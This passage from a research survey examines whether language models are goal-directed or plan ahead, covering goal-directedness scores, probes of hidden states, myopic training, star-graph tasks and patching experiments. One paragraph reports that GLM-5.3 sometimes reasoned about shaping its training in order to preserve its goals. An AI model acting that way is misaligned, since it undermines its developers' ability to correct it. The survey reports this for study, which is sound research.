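Later researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability, because a model can fail at a task either because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for a goal it has been given. Their measure is

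$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random and $R^*$ is the best result it could get by making full use of its abilities. If random towers of blocks average 15 cm, a model could build one of 17 cm and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had random errors of about 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically wrong by about 0.8 cm, and averaging four measurements reduces that to about 0.4 cm. To estimate $R^*$, the researchers separately asked each model to find one block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately.

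"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the oldest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning they didn't use their full ability on the task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

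The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of each model. But Everitt and colleagues measured only goals set in the prompt, so a high score could mean that a model is good at simulating a diligent character. A low score could reflect a competing aim from training, such as keeping answers short.

### Goals and beliefs in a maze

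In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal states as well as its choices. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, to cross grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on familiar layouts.

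When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, as we would expect from goal-directed behaviour. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggested that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. The same habit may partly explain the successful runs, where the model needed the key anyway.

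The researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's hidden states. The resulting map was blurry but usually placed the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Some mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of these moves would be correct on the map by chance, because an open grid often has two equally good moves out of four.

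Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its hidden states with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This worked only when they replaced the states at every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probe therefore shows that the hidden states contained information about the maze, but not that the model used the particular states the probe read.

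In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in October 2026, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that training might reinforce its present actions and so affect how later models behave. It appeared to be protecting goals it took to be its developers' own, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve harmful goals. The researchers' best guess is that this reasoning developed during reinforcement learning.

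## Predicting later words from hidden states

A model's output doesn't show what the network represented while producing it, so researchers began training probes on the hidden states of open models. If a probe can use the hidden states at the start of a response to predict how it will end, the model may have planned the ending. But some endings are easy to guess from the prompt, so a probe's score is weak evidence of planning without a good baseline.

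### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 story openings and asks it to continue each one by introducing a new animal. The researcher saves a hidden state from the last token of each prompt, before the model writes anything, and later records which animal the model introduces. In this simplified example, the animal is always a dog, a cat, a rabbit or a duck, and each appears in 250 stories.

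A simple probe gives each animal a score,

$$s_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w_a$ is a list of weights for animal $a$, and $b_a$ is a single number. The animal with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The researcher adjusts the weights using 600 of the stories, uses another 200 to choose settings such as which layer to read, and tests the probe on the last 200. The language model itself doesn't change.

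If the probe predicts the right animal in 130 of the 200 test stories, its accuracy is 65%, compared with 25% for guessing. But an opening about a pond makes a duck likely, and the hidden state will contain information about the pond whether or not the model has already selected a duck. A better baseline is a predictor given only the words of the prompt. If that predictor scored 60%, the hidden states would add only five percentage points.

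No baseline removes this problem completely. When a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt fully determines the response, so a powerful enough predictor could work out the animal from the prompt alone. A powerful enough probe could do the same from hidden states that merely recorded the prompt. Success with a simple probe is better evidence, because it suggests that the network has already done most of the computation needed to identify the animal.

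### A few tokens ahead

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, were among the first to look for later tokens in this way. They studied GPT-J, an open model trained on next-token prediction like GPT-3, but with 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". They took a single hidden state from the word "in" and tried to predict "York" and "City", the second and third tokens ahead. They tested predictions up to the fourth token ahead.

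Their simplest probes used only weighted sums, like the one above. Reading from the middle of the network, these probes predicted the second token correctly about a quarter of the time. A baseline based on how often pairs of tokens occur together in 900,000 documents was correct 20.1% of the time.

Another method predicted correctly more than 48% of the time. The researchers copied the hidden state from "in" into a separate run of GPT-J, at the end of an artificial prompt they had tuned to bring out information about later tokens, and GPT-J's remaining layers decoded it. However, this method also gives GPT-J the tokens in between. GPT-J receives "New" before it has to produce "York", so a copied state that carried only the idea of an American city might be enough. The simpler probes did not receive these tokens, so their small lead over the baseline is a fairer measure of how much one hidden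 state reveals about the exact words to come.

The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text there is probably more predictable than usual. With the tuned prompt, accuracy on the second token was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in the next token was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%. Some of the successes may have come from familiar phrases that GPT-J was already partway through. Multi-token names don't explain the result, though, since accuracy on them was 44%, slightly lower than the overall figure.

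Accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer, but accuracy on the token after it peaked in the middle layers. Information about later words therefore seems to be strongest before the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next one. Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning. Researchers would have to alter the training to find out whether the network stores this information for later use or produces it as a by-product of predicting the next token.

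### The topic of the next paragraph

In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) tested whether hidden states carry information about much later text. They asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, for two short paragraphs on different topics and saved its hidden states at the line break between them. They then copied these states, at every layer, into a run whose prompt contained only a line break, and let the model write.

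To compare the result with the original second paragraph, they used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers. The cosine distance between two such lists, $u$ and $v$, is

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and about 1 if the texts are unrelated. These are the averages over 1,000 texts:

| What the model received | Distance from the original paragraph |
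|---|---|
| A line break | 0.973 |
| A line break and the paragraph's first token | 0.616 |
| A line break and the paragraph's first two tokens | 0.303 |
| A line break with the copied hidden states | 0.214 |

The copied states include the last layer, which already determines the next token, so the useful comparison is with the rows that use real tokens. The copied states did only slightly better than two real tokens. In informal tests with longer topic names, Gemma wrote about "alternative energy sources" when the original paragraph was about alternative energy storage, as if the states had carried little more than "alternative energy". The original prompt had also named both topics, so Gemma only had to look up the second one.

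In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried a similar experiment on more natural text, using about 10 million paragraphs that Llama 3.2 3B had written in response to requests for articles and other pieces. They trained a linear map from the hidden states at each line break to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which another model turned back into text. GPT-4o-mini judged that 76% of the resulting paragraphs were on a subject at least related to the original's, compared with 4% of those Llama wrote from a blank prompt and 51% of those it wrote after seeing the original's first ten tokens. But only 3% of the decoded paragraphs shared even moderately specific details with the original.

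The 76% may therefore reflect the subject of the whole article. Most paragraphs in an article share its subject, so a map that had learned only that subject would score well. A blank prompt is too weak a baseline to rule this out. A better baseline would be how closely the decoded text matches other paragraphs from the same article.

Another experiment used pairs of unrelated topics to find out when information about the second paragraph appears. The researchers copied hidden states from different positions in Gemma's text and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. Similarity averaged 0.12 for positions before the line break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Gemma seems to have prepared little of the next paragraph until it was about to write it.

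In an earlier post on the same project, *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?* (2025), Pochinkov distinguished two ways a model might steer its text. It might represent a distant outcome and still head there after a disturbance, or it might follow well-learned formulas step by step and end up somewhere else if disturbed. Pochinkov thought the second explanation probably fitted the results better. If so, the results are weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour.

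### Properties of the whole response

A much broader claim comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, who argue that models plan at least part of their entire response when they read the prompt. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each came in a base version, which had only next-token training, and a version with further training to follow instructions. The probes were small neural networks, and they tried to predict six properties of the response:

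- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal introduced in a story
- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, after an explanation
- whether the chosen option would be correct
- whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly

The researchers scored the first two with rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the responses in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one:

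| Model | Length, base | Length, further trained | Steps, base | Steps, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

For the other four properties, the probes did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the option and 50% for each of the last two.

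The base models are the best guide to GPT-3. Their hidden states contained a good deal of information about the number of steps, so next-token training alone can produce this information. Information about length was much weaker in the base models. When the researchers tested the probes on prompts from a different collection, the correlations for length fell to between 0.23 and 0.35 in the base models and between 0.47 and 0.64 in the others.

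A probe could predict most of these properties even if the model had planned nothing. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a question about a capital city, and a maths problem with many parts needs more steps. A hidden state that recorded only the kind of question would therefore help a probe predict answer length and the number of steps. Predicting whether an answer will be correct seems even weaker evidence of planning, since a model doesn't plan to be wrong and the probe may have learned which questions are hard. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, but they needed to compare them with a predictor that read the prompt.

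If the first token of a response gives away the final answer, a probe can succeed just by predicting the next token. To prevent this shortcut, the researchers told the models to explain their reasoning before choosing an option, and discarded responses that began with the answer.

But the probes' data came from partial responses as well as prompts. To get more examples, the researchers cut responses off several tokens before the key word and saved the hidden states from there. They kept each shortened response in the same data split as its original, which suggests that the test set included some shortened responses. Part of the probes' accuracy may therefore come from text the model had already written.

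This could also explain why their probes' accuracy was high at the start of a response, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpreted this pattern as the model outlining its response, attending to local details and then completing the plan, but the probes may instead have done best near the positions that supplied their training examples.

When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes. The researchers concluded that the models had plans they couldn't report, but the probes may have extracted information that the models weren't using.

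### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to calling any of this planning. In their example, a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and a linear probe can perfectly predict every later number from a hidden state that contains only the current one. A model that always writes the same token is just as predictable, and neither model needs to plan.

The same problem affects a more recent study of how far ahead models plan. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, and each sequence began from a different height. The researchers used linear regression to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. They measured success with $R^2$, the share of variation in the guesses that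 the regression accounts for.

Hidden states predicted the next guess much better than guesses further ahead. But predictions of the guess three ahead improved as the sequence went on, and $R^2$ rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If $I$ is the text so far and $s$ is a possible continuation, then

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s).$$

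On their account, a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model produces, so the model is uncertain how to continue. It first relies on its general expectations, $P(s)$, and its early plan, the "false first step" of the title, keeps shifting. As its own output accumulates, $P(I \mid s)$ concentrates on fewer continuations and the plan stabilises.

Repetition could explain the rise more simply. The models always wrote their most probable token, which often leads to repetition. If Qwen began to repeat a short cycle of heights, anyone could predict the next few from those already written. The prompt implied that each guess should be independent of the last, but the models may not have complied. The study needed a baseline that predicted each guess from the earlier guesses alone.

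The regressions may also have overfitted. Each one in the three-guess analysis used only 69 examples, with hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, and the paper mentions no separate test set. A regression with so many inputs and so few examples can fit chance patterns, even with the penalty the researchers used to limit this. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain why the signal grew during the sequence, but it makes the $R^2$ values hard to interpret.

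In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for more. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2. When Llama continued a list of its own numbers, the average was about 9, as the theory predicts. But at two of the seven means, 30 and −30, Llama was further from the true mean when continuing its own numbers, and Qwen showed no significant difference at any mean. This experiment measured only outputs, so it provides little evidence about plans in the hidden states. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prose may not follow the same pattern.

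### Replacing what the probe reads

Hanna and Ameisen tested the objection on one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, choosing an animal for a story. They first repeated the probing experiment and got a similar result. The probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts each animal equally, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer of Llama 3 8B. It was close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 for the rest.

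The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, for example one that led to a fox with one that led to an owl. They ran the fox prompt but replaced the hidden states at its last token, at every layer, with those from the owl prompt. This technique is called activation patching. Everything the probe could have read at that position now came from the owl prompt, so if that information decided the animal, the model should have written about an owl.

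The story switched to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The models could still use the hidden states at earlier positions in the first prompt, which the researchers had not changed. This may be why copied states had much more influence in the experiments with blank prompts, where the model had no other information about the topic.

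The stories gave little sign of backward planning either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing their car. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing a fox.

The patching result doesn't rule out a plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that several features might determine the animal, and that a strong effect might require changing all of them. Their intervention also worked better on Llama 3, the only model they tested that Dong and colleagues had also studied, than on the Qwen3 models. Dong and colleagues' probe shows that Llama 3's hidden states at the end of the prompt contain information that predicts the animal well, but not that Llama 3 uses this information to choose the animal. They left causal tests to future work, though a developer who only wants to predict long or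 incorrect answers may not need one.

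## Experiments that alter the training

Wu and colleagues tested whether networks learn to store information for later tokens or produce it only as a by-product of predicting the next one. They trained models in pairs, one with ordinary next-token training and the other with an altered version that did not reward preparing for later tokens. If the altered model predicts text almost as well as the ordinary one, learning to store information for later tokens can't matter much.

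### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

The total loss is the sum of the losses at every position, $\ell = \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n$. A network uses the same parameters $\theta$ throughout, but the derivation is easier to follow if each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$, with all the copies equal. Since no position can read later hidden states, the loss $\ell_j$ depends only on the copies $\theta_1$ to $\theta_j$. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, is therefore a double sum:

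$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

For a text with three positions, this has six terms. In three of them $i = j$, so the loss at a position adjusts the computation at that position. In the other three, the off-diagonal terms $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ and $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$, a later loss adjusts an earlier computation.

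Next-token training therefore does favour preparation inside the network, even under teacher forcing, which settles part of the 2020 dispute over incentives. The training signal for this preparation may still be weak. Wu and colleagues measured the gradient in the open model Pythia-410M and found that the part from each position's own loss was larger throughout training than the part from later positions' losses.

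"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" proposed two explanations for why earlier hidden states help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help with the present prediction, because it may help with a later one. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps most with the present prediction also helps with later ones. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", representing "accountant" at "records" would be pre-caching, because it doesn't help predict "is". Representing it at "is" would fit the breadcrumbs hypothesis, because it helps the network choose "an" and is still available when the network writes the noun. So a network could plan a word in advance even if the breadcrumbs hypothesis is true.

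Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. Each forward pass can still read earlier hidden states, but its loss no longer affects how the network computes them. Parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

which means that, with the earlier passes held fixed, no other parameters for the current pass would predict the next token better on average. The myopia gap is the loss of the myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A large gap means that good predictions depend on pre-caching, while a small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

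### Tasks that reward preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which preparation should help a great deal. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy $x_n$. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, which is hard for a two-layer network to do in one pass. It is much easier to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it doesn't help with the output, and let later positions add up the results.

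| $p$ | Loss with myopic training | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

These losses are divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26, and the myopic models did little or no better.

When $p$ is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines anyway. A linear probe recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state after the first layer, which it couldn't have done from $x_n$ alone. This is clear evidence that training can teach a model to pre-cache. But a stored sine is only an input to a later answer, so pre-caching doesn't have to involve representing any later output.

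Multiplication gave a similar result. The researchers trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

They then tested whether the models could use filler. In a new set of problems, each number had at most five digits and was padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. Predicting a filler zero takes almost no computation, so the network can compute something else at that position. With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better, reaching 99% accuracy on the hardest problems, while the myopic model's accuracy on those problems fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model's training didn't encourage useful computation on the filler, and that the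 longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

### Ordinary text

Preparation mattered much less when the same design learned from ordinary text. The researchers trained several versions from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct token a probability about 13% higher than the myopic model. Being able to read earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one on the first few tokens of a text, where there was little earlier computation to draw on, but worse after that.

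Another version of the experiment measured how much accuracy the ordinary model lost on the present token by preparing for later ones. It used a network that read the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier tokens, so its own computation had to serve only the present token. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. janus had argued that a network will sometimes give up a little accuracy on the present token to prepare for harder ones ahead, and in this model the sacrifice was very small.

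Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with model size, and they concluded that pre-caching becomes significant in larger models. However, the models had already had ordinary training, and the researchers trained them further on only 10 million short passages. A large model that had come to rely on pre-caching may not have had time to adjust to myopic training, so the switch itself may have caused some of the growth in the gap.

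Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for the same computation. They inserted an extra token after every real one and had the network make its predictions there. Positions more than 64 tokens later could read only the hidden states of the real tokens, which could therefore specialise in preparation. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion.

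At least half of that improvement came from the extra computation. A control model that had the extra tokens but used them for both jobs had a loss only about 0.02 higher than the model that separated the jobs. This difference was about the same at every size. Against another control, which kept the hidden states of all the tokens available, the separated model's advantage grew from 0.008 to 0.021 as model size increased. Preparing and predicting seem to compete, but it isn't clear that they compete more in larger models.

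A network that hasn't learned to prepare for later words can also compute features that don't help it predict the next one. It uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to identify an occupation at "is", where this helps, it may also do so at "records", where it doesn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Myopic training doesn't prevent it, so a model's hidden states may contain a lot of information about later words even when the myopia gap is small.

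Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each kind of training signal had shaped a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that made no difference to the next move, circuit sharing (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.9) appeared to have contributed more than pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1). But circuit sharing couldn't always replace pre-caching. In another task, a model had to find which tokens most often followed the letter A, which required recording each token's predecessor before that information was useful. Two-layer models with myopic training never learned the task.

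### The star graph

The off-diagonal terms can teach preparation only if later tokens are hard to predict without that preparation. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task in which a shortcut makes the later tokens easy to predict, so the network never learns to make the first choice.

The task uses a star-shaped map, with several arms leading out from a central node. Suppose there are two arms, one running 7, 3, 9, 4 and the other 7, 5, 1, 8. The prompt lists the connections in random order, such as "9 4, 7 5, 1 8, 7 3, 5 1, 3 9", and asks for the path from 7 to 8. The only choice is whether to go first to 3 or 5. A person could easily decide by starting at 8 and working backwards through 1 to 5.

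Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct path so far at every step:

| Path so far | Correct next node | The easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the arm back from 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Find the connection that starts with 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Find the connection that starts with 1 |

The network soon learns to look up connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the lookup works, the losses on 1 and 8 are close to zero, and so are the off-diagonal terms that come from them. Only the loss on the first choice can still train the network to trace the arm backwards.

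That loss gives very little guidance. A network that guesses between two arms has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Learning just one of the backward steps doesn't reduce it, because the final answer is still no better than a guess. If each step had ten possible operations and the path took four steps to trace, the network would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with path length, though this depends on assumptions about how networks learn.

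They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, on 200,000 maps and tested it on new ones of the same shape. These are its scores on arms of five nodes, counting the centre:

| Arms | Guessing | Ordinary training | True path hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

With ordinary training, GPT-2 Large chose an arm at random. Given a random first node, it almost always followed that node's arm to the end, wherever it led, as the lookup explanation predicts. Mamba, a network with a different design, failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

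When given the correct first node, a smaller model completed the path almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 nodes. The failure here therefore didn't come from small errors accumulating, which is a common argument against language models. By that argument, a 1% chance of error per token gives an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

The researchers hid the true path by replacing it in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the map alone. The node just before the goal is the easiest to find, and the model could then work backwards from there. It did learn the later nodes first. But this method failed with arms of 20 nodes, and a small model trained from scratch solved only the simplest maps.

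Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories may present the same difficulty. A writer has to decide early that a traitor is secretly a double agent, but a model in training can predict the revelation from the chapters before it, and so may never learn to prepare for it. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

### Learning the first choice

Small changes to the training can make the task learnable. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, began by reproducing the failure in small transformers, which guessed even on maps of only nine nodes. They learned to solve small maps when Frydenlund did any of the following:

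- hid or replaced some of the nodes in the true path during training
- asked for the path to any node on an arm, not just the last
- mixed arms of different lengths
- trained the models on certain branching trees and tested them on stars

All of these changes keep next-token training with teacher forcing. Frydenlund explains that each gives the network easier versions of the problem. If the goal is next to the centre, the correct first choice is the goal itself. If it is two steps away, the network has to trace back one connection, and it can build up to longer paths from there. Mixing lengths works even though the network can still use the lookup shortcut, so the shortcut alone doesn't make the task unlearnable.

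This refutes the strongest reading of the star-graph result, that next-token training can't teach a model to look ahead. But none of the changes worked reliably as the maps grew. When Frydenlund used a setup closer to the original, with a fixed set of training maps, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

Frydenlund also questions whether choosing an arm is the hard part. In one experiment, the models had to write down the first and last node of every arm before giving the path. They correctly identified the first nodes and the last nodes, but in 76 of 80 runs they failed to learn the task because they couldn't match each first node with the right last one. Matching them requires following each arm from one end to the other, but not choosing between arms. The star graph may therefore test the ability to trace connections more than the ability to plan, although planning a route also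 involves tracing connections.

Another solution is multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once during training but still writes one at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maps with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training maps, while models with next-token training stayed at 50% however many maps they had. The paper also shows that, in a simplified network, the extra prediction teaches the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it.

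The same study tried maps that branch at every step, so that looking up the next connection is never enough. On these maps, next-token training did begin to work as the researchers added data, though multi-token training usually worked better. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token objectives consistently made models worse at predicting the next token.

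Where the model gets the map also matters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), each model learned the connections of one fixed map during training instead of reading them in the prompt. With next-token training, models could choose the correct first node for goals whose full paths they had never seen, on maps of up to 50,000 nodes. They could do so even when the researchers trained them on only the first node of each path.

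The models' internal representations of nodes on the same arm were similar. A model could make the first choice by picking the neighbour of the centre whose representation was most like the goal's, without tracing the path one connection at a time. A model may therefore make the right first choice without planning the rest of the route.

### Planning horizons

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked how far ahead a model computes before it produces any output. They trained networks from scratch on either next-token or multi-token prediction, using the design of the smallest GPT-3 model with a different position encoding.

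Hidden states contain too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers trained another network to summarise them as a limited set of codes. One code, $A$, summarised the model's computation on the prompt, and another, $B$, summarised the final hidden state from which it chose a later token. They then estimated the mutual information between the two,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

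This is 0 if the codes are independent. If each code has two equally likely values and knowing one always reveals the other, it is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

In an artificial language with a fixed grammar, the mutual information between the prompt and each token the model wrote was highest for the first token. By ten tokens later, it had fallen to about a fifth of that value. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly.

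The pattern was different when the models had to find a path through a map. On four-node paths, the prompt states contained more information about the second middle node than the first. The second is next to the goal, so this would make sense if the network was working backwards. On six-node paths, the mutual information stayed fairly high along the whole path.

Each map also had a second correct path and a decoy that didn't reach the goal. For problems that the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt states revealed about the correct path it hadn't taken and about the decoy:

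| Training | Accuracy, 4 nodes | Accuracy, 6 nodes | Unused path compared with decoy, 4 nodes | Unused path compared with decoy, 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 92% | 60% | 7.6 times | 1.45 times |
| Multi-token | 88% | 85% | 6.3 times | 1.82 times |

The models evidently distinguished the two paths that reached the goal from the one that didn't. But a random choice among the three would be right two-thirds of the time, so 60% on the longer problems is weak evidence of planning. Across all tasks, the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

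Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rightly avoid treating mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The prompt contains the whole map, so the network's hidden states could contain information about later nodes even if the network never used it to choose a path. The comparison between tasks is more informative, since it suggests that the same design can carry information further ahead when the task requires it.

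### From small models to GPT-3

GPT-3's training also favoured preparing for later tokens, but nobody knows how much the model learned to do so. GPT-3 has about sixty times as many parameters as the largest model in the myopia experiments. It was also trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, compared with at most 64 in those experiments, and longer passages offer more opportunities to prepare. Both differences make pre-caching more likely in GPT-3 than in the small GPT-2 model, but the Pythia results are too uncertain to predict how much more.

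The star-graph failure is a poor guide to GPT-3's ordinary writing. GPT-3's training text contained easy and hard versions of many problems, much like Frydenlund's mixture of short and long arms. The model could also learn which words rhyme, or what accountants do, from many different texts, whereas each star graph was new and appeared only in the prompt. But broad training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to look ahead on an unfamiliar task. GPT-2 Large had learned from varied web text before Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it on star graphs, and it could still only guess.

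Ordinary prose is probably more like the artificial grammar than like the maps, since most words depend more on nearby words than on a distant goal. If so, GPT-3's hidden states should contain much more information about the next few words than about the end of a paragraph.

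## Intervening on a planned word in sentences and code

Researchers can test whether a network uses information about a coming word by changing that information and observing the effect on the network's output. If weakening a representation of "accountant" leaves "an" just as likely, something else determined the article, even if a probe could accurately decode the noun from the network's activations.

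A probe can succeed because attention copies information forward, even if no later computation uses the copy. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found this in models completing rhyming couplets. In the largest models they tested from three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the hidden state there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the copy at the line break.

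Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may push a hidden state far outside its normal range and alter the output for reasons unrelated to the planned word. The best evidence is an intervention that changes the output in a specific way the researchers predicted, such as from "an" to "a", when random interventions of a similar kind don't have that effect.

### The "an" neuron

*We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes an early intervention on GPT-2 Large's choice between "a" and "an". Miller and Neo wrote a prompt about someone who picks a pear from a pear tree, ending with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an". They then ran the lemon prompt again, setting one neuron at a time to its value from the apple prompt. Changing a single neuron in layer 31 of 36 recovered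 half of the original difference between the scores for "an" and "a".

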